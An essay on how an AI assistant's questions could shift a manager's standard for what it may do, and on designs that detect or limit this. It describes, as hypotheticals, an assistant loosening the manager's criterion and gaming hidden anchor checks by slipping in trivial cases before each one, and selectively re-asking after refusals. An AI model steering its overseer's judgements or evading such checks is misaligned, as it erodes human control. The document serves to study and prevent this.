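The model can't estimate both the manager's strictness and the severity of the requests from her verdicts alone. If she forbids more this month, she may have become stricter, or the requests may have become worse. Exam agencies separate the two by having several raters mark the same papers. With only one manager, the designer would need to repeat the same anchor requests in every period or get severity ratings from other people. This is more important with an adaptive learner, because the severity of its queries changes as it learns.

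Testing agencies don't always find much drift when they monitor their raters. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay raters became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on students' results was less than one point, on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points. Shifts in opposite directions may have partly cancelled out, and essays are only part of a student's result. Measurement Inc. also scores tests commercially, so it has an interest in finding little drift. Still, the result suggests that people can apply a standard fairly steadily when trained on a written scoring guide. The manager has no such guide, because her answers are supposed to supply it.

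### When the answers determine the order

Anchors can reveal that a standard has moved, but not whether the questions caused the shift. Researchers usually test this by *counterbalancing*, which means giving different judges the same cases in different orders. Suppose half the managers are randomly assigned to see severe requests first, and the other half see mild ones first. A difference between the two groups' verdicts on the same case is then an effect of order. Ten cases can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, so experimenters normally choose a small set in which each case appears equally often in each position, or give each judge a separate random order.

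Counterbalancing works less well when people use it to remove an order effect by averaging the results. In an older trolley experiment that Wiegmann and colleagues discuss, averaging the two orders would put acceptance of Switch at 86%, but 94% of people accepted it when they had seen no other case. Averaging cancels order effects only if they are equally strong in both directions, and refusing one case seems to affect later judgments more than approving one does.

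The order of an adaptive learner's questions depends on the judge's answers, so nobody can assign it in advance. Suppose managers' criteria are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and no question affects them. The assistant asks everyone about a case at 50, then asks those who allow it about a case at 75 and those who forbid it about a case at 25. It then asks everyone about a case at 60.

Only 20% of the managers who saw the severe case at 75 forbid the case at 60, while all of those who saw the mild case at 25 forbid it. The lenient managers got the severe case because they were lenient, but a comparison of the two groups would seem to show a huge contrast effect, with severe cases making people lenient and mild ones making them strict. Logs from a deployed assistant are full of comparisons like this, and collecting more of them would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

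The designer still controls the first query. The assistant could start at 30 with half the managers and at 70 with the others, again by lottery, and then give everyone the same test cases. Different verdicts on these cases would show that the starting point had influenced the managers. Comparing the criteria the assistant inferred would be less conclusive. An early mistake can leave a halving strategy stuck in the wrong half of the range, and which mistakes are likely depends on where the strategy starts.

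### Comparisons that still work

The most direct design uses a *random-order control group*. A lottery assigns each manager either to the adaptive assistant or to one that asks about randomly chosen cases, and both groups then judge the same new cases. The lottery should give the groups similar standards at the start, so any later difference, apart from noise, must come from the questioning.

The designer should compare both the average and the spread of the verdicts, in case adaptive questions push managers in opposite directions. The control group doesn't show what managers would have said without any earlier questions, since random cases can also influence people. A third group that goes straight to the test cases would help show this.

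The groups could differ because the adaptive managers saw a different mix of cases, or because the cases they saw depended on their own answers. A *yoked* design separates these explanations by giving each adaptive manager's queries, in the same order, to a randomly chosen partner.

Yoking also solves the problem of the misleading logs. In the example with cases at 75 and 25, a lottery would decide which partners saw which case, so lenient and strict partners would be equally common in both sets. If the cases had no influence, about 60% of the partners in each set would forbid the case at 60. A real contrast effect would make the percentages differ.

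Comparing the adaptive managers with their partners is harder to interpret. An assistant that has found a manager's criterion at 60 will ask mostly about cases near 60. If her partner's criterion is 30, he refuses nearly all of them without much thought. His session is therefore much easier than hers, and easy cases can themselves affect confidence and attention. The designer could reduce this difference by pairing managers who gave similar answers to a few preliminary questions, although those questions might also influence them.

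A *delayed retest on fresh cases* shows whether the effect lasts. Some weeks after the questioning, a person or a program with no stake in the answers asks the managers about cases they have never seen. The managers can't repeat remembered verdicts on fresh cases, and their answers show whether any change extends beyond the cases the assistant asked about. The designer needs to know how severe the fresh cases are, and could have other people rate them beforehand, as Levari and colleagues did for their ethics proposals. It is safer still to prepare two matched sets and give half the managers set A before the questioning and set B afterwards, and the other half the reverse.

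The retest also needs a control group, because standards can change on their own. *Moral Change or Noise?* fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. Models from two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). For the least consistent people, a model trained on one session usually became less accurate over later sessions. If all the managers are a little stricter after a month, including those who answered random questions, the adaptive questions are probably not the cause.

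A company with one manager can't split managers into groups, but it could toss a coin each morning to decide whether the assistant questions her adaptively or in random order that day. Each day would end with a few test cases. Over a few months this could reveal an effect that fades overnight. An effect that lasts for weeks would carry over into the random-order days and make the difference between the two kinds of day look too small.

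### How anchors fail

The manager may remember an anchor and repeat her earlier verdict to be consistent or to save effort. Suppose the 1,000 managers in the earlier example did this for 70% of the anchors. About 45 verdicts would change instead of 150, with around 28 going one way and 17 the other. A split that uneven is quite likely to happen by chance, so the test would miss the same underlying drift it detected before.

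Researchers therefore disguise repeated cases. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names between rounds, while Boerstler and colleagues shuffled the patients' positions on the screen and the order of their features. Leaving more time between rounds also helps. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each one, then did it again five weeks to ten months later. The reader put the boundaries in much the same places but often chose different labels, despite having invented the labelling scheme. A manager can't always wait months, though, and disguising an office request is riskier than changing a name in a trolley problem because the new wording may change what the request means. If "delete the 2021 contract drafts" becomes "remove old agreement files", she may reasonably think the second request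 covers signed agreements too.

Anchors are also cases, so they can shift the standard they are meant to measure. Take the adaptation-level rule from earlier, with a = 0.1, and suppose the assistant's ordinary queries always match the manager's current criterion and so don't move it. If the assistant also adds an anchor at 90 ten times, her criterion rises from 60 to about 79.5, entirely because of the anchors. Following each anchor at 90 with one at 30 would nearly cancel the effect under this rule, but under the precedent model an approved anchor could still serve as a precedent. To test whether the anchors are shifting the standard, the designer could give some managers the anchors throughout the questioning and others only at the end, then compare their final verdicts.

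A learner that can recognise the anchors may be able to work around them. Suppose the designers reward the assistant for permitted work and penalise it when anchor verdicts change. The assistant has loosened the manager's criterion from 60 to 80, and an anchor is due. Under the same adaptation-level rule, three queries about trivial cases at 10 would bring her criterion back to about 61 before the anchor, and the assistant could then loosen it again. The assistant wouldn't need to understand drift to do this, since training would favour any sequence of queries that kept the anchor verdicts steady and the permissions broad.

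The learner could also shift the judge's standard on other kinds of request without changing her verdicts on the anchors. If every anchor concerns deleting files, the test is little help in detecting whether she has become more willing to let the assistant email clients. Someone other than the learner should therefore choose the anchors, make them look like ordinary requests, vary when they appear and draw them from every kind of request that matters. Keeping her anchor verdicts out of the learner's training data would also make it harder for the learner to identify the anchors.

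Even a well-hidden anchor shows only that the judge's verdicts have changed systematically. She may have started using "forbidden" more sparingly, or learned a new fact, such as that the company keeps backups. The designer can check for the second possibility by asking her what she thinks the action would do. Telling a new use of the word from a new standard is harder, but asking her what the assistant should do in each case, instead of which label fits, may help.

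### Reference answers and right answers

Companies that label data often mix in cases with known answers, called *gold-standard items*, to catch careless workers. The designer treats the gold-standard verdict as right, so a worker who disagrees with it has made a mistake. Anchors are also fixed cases inserted among the ordinary ones, but their verdicts serve only as points of comparison. If the manager forbids an anchor in March and allows it in June, neither verdict is automatically wrong.

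Treating her March verdict as a gold standard assumes that her earlier standard was correct. That may be reasonable if the assistant's questions have worn her down, but not if she has since learned something. Testing agencies are in a better position because they can defend an original score by pointing to the scoring guide.

Correcting a judge on gold-standard items can also move her criterion, even when every correction is accurate. In Wolfe's melanoma experiment, a block with feedback made people less willing to diagnose melanoma in the next block if melanomas had been rare, and more willing if half the pictures had shown melanomas. The effect was as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first, so it did not wear off within 80 pictures.

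Suppose a company trains the manager on gold-standard requests, half of them violations, and tells her after each verdict whether she was right. If only one in twenty of her real requests is a violation, she may return to work too ready to forbid things. Matching the share of violations to her real work might instead make her too reluctant to forbid them. Whether someone has a melanoma is a matter of fact, and nobody seems to have run the same experiment on judgments about what an assistant may do. Still, a designer who uses corrections to prevent drift should check that the corrections aren't causing it.

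Corrections also make an anchor unusable for measuring later drift. Once the assistant has told the manager that she forbade this request in March, her next verdict on it mostly shows whether she accepts the correction. The designer would therefore need a separate set of anchors that nobody comments on.

*Moral Change or Noise?* suggests that, for some people, a gentler use of inconsistent verdicts is to show them where they have contradicted themselves. The assistant could show the manager her March and June verdicts, without saying which is right, and ask which she stands by and why. Her reasons might reveal that she had learned about the backups or misread the request. But she would still be judging by her June standard, and if the questions had made her more lenient, she would probably choose the more lenient verdict.

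## Protocols that limit the learner's influence

Warnings, payment for consistency, expertise and time to reflect all failed to prevent shifts in people's standards in the experiments with coloured dots and trolley cases, so relying on the manager to guard her own standard may not be enough. The alternative is to limit which cases the learner can show, in what order, and what it gains from the answers. Nobody seems to have tested such restrictions on people deciding what an AI system may do. Most of the evidence comes from surveys about health and money, where researchers have long looked for ways to measure a person's limit without changing it.

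### The cost of giving up adaptive questions

The most drastic restriction is to fix the whole list of questions in advance. A fixed list can still influence the manager, but the learner can't tailor it to her answers. How many extra questions this requires depends on how precisely the learner needs to know where she draws the line. Suppose there are 100 requests in order of severity, and she allows everything up to some point and forbids the rest. If she is consistent, bisection finds that point in at most 7 questions. A fixed list needs nearly all 100, because any request it leaves out could be the one next to her line. But nine evenly spaced questions are enough to place the line within ten requests.

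As a compromise, the learner can ask questions in batches, choosing each batch only after the judge has answered the whole previous batch. *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds* (2020) shows that with k batches and n ordered cases, the number of questions needed grows in proportion to k × n^(1/k). With two batches, the first could contain every tenth case from 10 to 90, in random order. If the judge allows 60 and forbids 70, the second contains the nine cases in between.

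| Method | Most questions needed for 100 cases | Times her answers affect what she sees next |
|---|---|---|
| Bisection | 7 | 6 |
| Three batches | 12 | 2 |
| Two batches | 19 | 1 |
| Fixed list | 100 | 0 |

In a two-batch protocol, consistent answers to the first batch leave only ten possible second batches, so the designer could write them all beforehand and test them on other people. The first batch can also reveal contradictions that bisection cannot, such as forbidding 50 and allowing 70. However, the second batch consists entirely of doubtful cases, and this narrow range may itself shift the judge's criterion.

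In practice, adaptive questions probably save less than the table suggests, because real prohibitions have many dimensions and bisection works on only one. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell positive words from negative ones, using annotators simulated from real people's ratings. It reached 75% accuracy after about 1,300 labels when it chose the words and after more than 2,000 when the words were random. That is a much smaller saving than asking 7 questions instead of 100.

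Asking for more information per question can make up for choosing the questions at random. When the simulated annotators ranked four random words and marked where the positive ones ended, 315 rankings were enough. A person takes about 17 seconds per ranking and 4.4 per label, so the random rankings would take about 91 minutes and the chosen labels about 95. However, the simulation assumes that answers don't depend on earlier questions, so it can't show which method would influence a real annotator less.

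With real people, the advantage of adaptive questions can disappear. In *How to measure time preferences*, Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues (2013) asked people to choose between money now and money later, and found no consistent advantage for an adaptive method over a fixed sequence. Adaptive questions can also cause problems in environmental surveys, which often ask whether someone would pay a certain price to protect, say, a river, then ask about a higher price after a "yes" and a lower one after a "no". *Estimation using contingent valuation data from a 'dichotomous choice with follow-up' questionnaire* reports that the values implied by the two answers are closely related but not identical.

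According to *Controlling starting-point bias in double-bounded contingent valuation surveys*, earlier researchers found that the follow-up question no longer made estimates more precise once they corrected for the first question's influence. The paper offers a correction that keeps some of the gain in precision. Cooper, Hanemann and Signorello (2001), in *One-and-One-Half Bound Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation*, proposed changing the questions instead. People hear the range of possible prices at the start and get a second question only if their first answer leaves the other end of the range open, which keeps much of the gain.

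### How much the search itself matters

Health economists have tested more directly whether the method of searching for a person's limit affects the result. In a *time trade-off*, people say how many years in full health would be as good as a longer life with some condition. If 14 healthy years seem as good as 20 with the condition, the condition's value is 14/20, or 0.7. Researchers usually find the equivalent number of healthy years through a series of choices.

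Lenert, Cher and Goldstein (1998), in *The effect of search procedures on utility elicitations*, randomly assigned healthy volunteers to one of two computer programs that differed only in how they searched. One moved steadily in steps, while the other, called ping-pong, alternated between high and low values. The stepwise program produced values 0.10 to 0.15 higher. The gap remained two and three weeks later, with no sign of people converging on a single true value. The first session need not have changed participants permanently, because repeating the same search could recreate the gap each time.

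The first question also affects the results. In *Influenced from the start*, values differed by an average of 0.19 between the lowest and highest starting points. Burone and Leitner (2025) found strong evidence of the same bias in how much people would pay for better health.

But Spencer, Tomeny and colleagues (2018), in *Do time trade-off values fully capture attitudes*, found that adaptivity had little effect. They randomly assigned people to versions whose later questions either depended on earlier answers or were random, and analysed results from 1,339 people. After dropping one health state from each of two versions, the researchers found the values similar enough to combine. Everyone started with the same choice, between 20 years with the condition and 10 in full health. Perhaps the starting point and the pattern of the search matter more than whether the search responds to answers.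 If so, a designer who removes adaptivity but always starts with the payroll may leave the larger problem in place.

The length of the questioning can also influence answers. Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues (2013), in *Time trade-off*, point out that bisection always takes the same number of questions, whereas in stepwise searches people may notice that certain answers end the task sooner. A manager who learns that "allowed" ends the questions has a reason to say it. Asking her the same number of questions whatever she answers removes this incentive, but it means asking some that the learner doesn't need.

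Another option is to keep an adaptive search but make it hard to notice. The assistant could interleave separate searches for deleting, emailing and sharing, asking one question from each in turn. Pinto-Prades, Sánchez-Martínez and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing preference reversals*, found that hiding the search in this way made people's valuations of health conditions agree better with their direct choices. People with more precise preferences had fewer reversals in any case. Spencer and colleagues also tried interleaving, and the values they obtained with it could mostly be combined with the rest, so the benefit may depend on the task. Interleaving takes little extra effort, but it would also make it harder for the manager to notice a series of questions designed to loosen the standard.

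### Balanced streams and limits on steps

Restrictions can also apply to the mix of cases. In a *balanced stream*, every block of questions covers the same range of severity and contains the same share of clear violations. The learner may supply only a few of the questions in each block. The best evidence for this approach comes from the mock ethics board, where students who saw a stable mix rejected ambiguous proposals about as often at the end as at the start.

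Under the adaptation-level rule, if the assistant chose every case, it could pull the manager's criterion from 60 towards 90 by asking only about cases at 90. Suppose instead that it chooses two cases in every ten and the other eight average 60. Even if both chosen cases are at 90, the overall average is only 66, and her criterion would settle near there. With this limit, asking seven chosen questions requires asking 28 others. Those are mostly clear cases, so her verdicts on them reveal little about where her criterion is, though they do show whether she is still reading.

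A balanced stream still influences the judge's standard. If the fixed cases averaged 40, the same rule would pull her criterion towards 40, so whoever picks the mix has some power over it. Copying the mix of requests she would normally see is probably the easiest choice to defend, but it may be impractical if only one request in a thousand is a clear violation.

A cap on the change in severity between consecutive queries sounds similar but does much less. If the cap is 10 points and the assistant starts from 60, it can ask about 70, then 80, then stay at 90. Under the adaptation-level rule, the judge's criterion reaches 78.3 after ten queries, compared with 79.5 without the cap. The cap would also rule out bisection's second question, which is 25 points from its first. Under the precedent model, the cap could even do harm, because small steps let one approval lead to the next. There is no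 good evidence that small steps loosen a judge's standard more than large ones, so the case for this restriction is the weakest. A limit on the average severity of the last twenty queries would be more useful.

### Keeping the beneficiary away from the questions

If an assistant benefits from getting permission, a separate program can handle the questioning. The assistant would submit the kinds of action it might need, and the program would pick the cases, word them, set their order and record the verdicts. The assistant would then have no opportunity to discover which orders get more approvals.

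The separation has to cover rewards as well as tasks. A question-chooser that is rewarded for predicting the manager's verdicts still gains if she becomes more predictable. A simple program that draws cases at random from an agreed list and gains nothing from her answers is safer. The assistant can also influence the list. If it submits fifty requests to email salary data, they will make up most of the cases the manager sees and may make everything else look mild, so each kind of request needs a quota.

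Direct evidence on these protocols is scarce. The nearest test is of context swapping, which had mixed results in simulations. Kanwal and Tran similarly distinguish, in their mathematics, between the AI's actions, which it learns, and the *interaction structure*, which designers and institutions set. The structure covers how the system presents information, frames options and asks for input. But Kanwal and Tran would also let the system consider how presentation affects people when planning its actions, which partly undoes the separation.

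This arrangement causes delays. A client may be waiting for a document while the separate program works through its list. The company could let the assistant ask about urgent actions directly, provided that each answer applies only to the action in question and is never used to learn the rule.

### More than one judge

With several judges, the company can offset the effect of order by giving each judge the cases in a different order and combining their verdicts. *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation* describes a survey that used two versions for this reason, one starting with the smallest health gains and the other with the largest. If seeing severe cases first raises the criterion by 6 points and seeing mild cases first lowers it by 6, the average across groups of equal size is right.

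Errors from different question orders cancel only partly if one order has a stronger effect than the other, as in the trolley experiments. An influence that every order shares doesn't cancel at all. If the learner has stopped showing clear violations and this makes every judge 5 points stricter, a hundred judges will agree on a line that is 5 points too low, and their agreement will look like good evidence for that line.

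Using several judges also changes whose standard the assistant learns. The office manager may have good reasons for being stricter than her colleagues, and averaging their answers with hers would produce a more lenient standard than her own. It might be better to use the colleagues to find the cases where question order matters. If 80% of them forbid sharing a client folder when the questions come in one order and 40% do in the other, the assistant could treat that action as unsettled and ask the manager every time.

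### Rules first, or cases side by side

The manager could also write down her rules before the assistant asks about any cases. The assistant's questions can't have influenced those rules, and she can check her verdicts against them. But people's stated rules are often incomplete, as some of the written rules about email addresses and stealing bread were.

Stated rules may also be too permissive. In a poster, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2023), 100 people considered six situations in which someone could kill one person to save many. Some judged whether killing one to save 50 was right, and approved in an average of 4.02 situations. Others stated how many lives would have to be saved to make the killing right, and their answers implied approval of killing one to save 50 in an average of 5.55. The second question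 presupposes that some number would be enough, which may have nudged people towards naming one. Similarly, "How many client records may I share without asking?" presupposes that some sharing is fine, so it may lead to a more permissive rule.

Side-by-side comparison has better support, at least for making verdicts consistent. In the main experiment of *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people judged five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent, then judged them again. Inconsistency, measured as the sum of the differences between the two verdicts in each pair, fell by 23% among people who saw the cases separately the second time and by 38% among those who saw each pair on one screen. The assistant could show the manager the request to email the salary list next to the request to share the folder containing it.

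Showing two cases together can make the verdicts consistent, but it can also change them. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports that when people saw the cases separately, they rated killing someone directly to save many others as worse than killing someone indirectly to save a few. When they saw the cases together, they rated the direct killing as better. On a scale where higher numbers mean more right, the averages in the poster were 0.13 for direct killing and 1.32 for indirect killing when seen separately, and 0.59 and 0.50 when seen together. Since the last two differ by only 0.09, it would be fairer to say that the original difference disappeared in that experiment.

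Barak-Corren, Bazerman and colleagues (2017), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, found a larger change. Among people who saw only a train that they could divert to save three workers at the cost of one, 75.5% would divert it. Others faced this emergency and a second one at the same time, and could act in only one. Of these, 18.1% diverted the train, 45% dropped a man in front of a second train to save five, and 37.2% did nothing. Anyone who accepts both acts would rather save five than three, which explains part of the drop in diverting. It doesn't explain why the share who did nothing rose from 24.5% to 37.2%, though that rise narrowly missed significance.

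Barak-Corren and colleagues think that comparison pushes people towards principles they can easily put into words, such as saving the most lives or never doing harm. If so, showing the manager cases side by side could favour simple rules over distinctions that she makes reliably but can't explain. Side-by-side comparison also lets whoever picks the pairs influence her judgements, because a request may look harmless next to one case and reckless next to another.

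### Freezing the least informed standard

A protocol that removed all of the learner's influence would leave the manager with her initial standard, which could be the worst she will ever have. She may not yet know that the company keeps nightly backups, or have thought about what counts as a record. The students' first choices of microwave oven, for example, were hardly worth preserving.

This is a serious objection to treating the first verdicts as final, but the restrictions don't require that. Before giving her first recorded verdict, the manager could learn by reading a varied set of requests and asking what each would do. Attema and colleagues note that people tend to learn during a time trade-off and that researchers usually handle this with a warm-up task. The warm-up cases will influence the manager too, so the assistant shouldn't choose them.

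She should also be free to change her mind later. If she reads the company's policy or talks to a lawyer, the assistant can adopt her new verdict straight away. Changes that follow a long series of the assistant's own questions, with no new fact behind them, are more difficult, and the assistant could hold these back until someone checks them.

Kanwal and Tran, who would limit influence instead of trying to eliminate it, go further in *Constructive Alignment* and propose a way to measure it. Their limits compare the person's expected preferences at each time t with those expected under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two, the system must satisfy

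Σ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

where B is an influence budget for the whole interaction. Suppose the manager's criterion would stay at 60 with randomly ordered questions, and the assistant's questions move it to 63. Then Δ is 3, and a budget of 100 runs out after 33 queries even if her criterion moves no further.

The formulas have two gaps. First, Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but it limits the distance from the baseline, so with δ = 5 a single query could move her criterion the full 5 points. Second, the formulas compare averages. If the assistant's questions are equally likely to leave her at 50 or at 70, her expected criterion is still 60 and the measured influence is zero. Comparing the full distributions would fix this, but estimating what her criterion would have been under the baseline would still require the kind of control group used to test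 for drift.

Some of Kanwal and Tran's other conditions are easier to apply. The system shouldn't make the person's factual errors worse, and when it is unsure what the person wants, it should favour actions that keep their options open. An assistant following the second rule would archive old drafts instead of deleting them. Kanwal and Tran also think the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a tool that asks one question a month would have much lighter requirements than one that asks fifty a day.

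### Letting the judge review her verdicts

The manager could check the held-back changes herself. Some weeks after the questioning, a program with no stake in the answers would collect the cases where her verdict had changed and mix in some where it hadn't. For each case, it would show her the request, her earlier and later verdicts, and any relevant fact she had learned in between. She would then choose which verdict to keep. If she couldn't decide, the assistant would have to ask her each time. Until she had reviewed a case, the stricter verdict would apply.

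*Fallible but improvable* includes a condition close to this, in which a third group saw each pair of cases together after looking at their own first verdicts and assessing whether those verdicts were consistent. Inconsistency fell by 48%, compared with 38% for people who only saw the pairs together, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.069). The third group left 29% of its inconsistent pairs unchanged. Recognising an inconsistency was neither necessary nor sufficient for reducing it, so the manager needs the option of leaving a case undecided.

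The experiment can't show whether the revised verdicts were better, because the inconsistency score falls by the same amount whether someone relaxes the stricter verdict or tightens the more lenient one. The participants also compared two similar cases, whereas the manager would compare two verdicts on the same case.

Most importantly, the review is another round of questioning, so anything that can influence the manager in the first round can influence her again. Waiting gives a temporary shift time to fade, but a lasting shift would easily pass the review, and the record would then show that she had considered both verdicts and approved the change.

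The choice of which cases to reopen matters as much here as before. The health-care survey paused to let people reconsider when they gave an unexpected answer to an easy opening question, which is a sensible way to catch misreadings. But if an assistant asked "Are you sure?" only after refusals, the manager could end up allowing more requests without any change in her standard. Suppose she is equally likely to allow or forbid each of 100 borderline requests every time she judges it. She will refuse about 50 at first and allow about 25 of those when asked again, so she ends up allowing about 75 instead of 50.

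The judge's choices in the review can also become precedents for later verdicts, and explaining them may commit her to reasons that she made up on the spot. A second review could check the first, but it would have the same problems. The designer therefore has to decide beforehand how many reviews there will be and what happens to unsettled cases. Old drafts can simply be kept, which only takes up storage. For a document that a client needs today, refusing has a downside too, and somebody has to decide.
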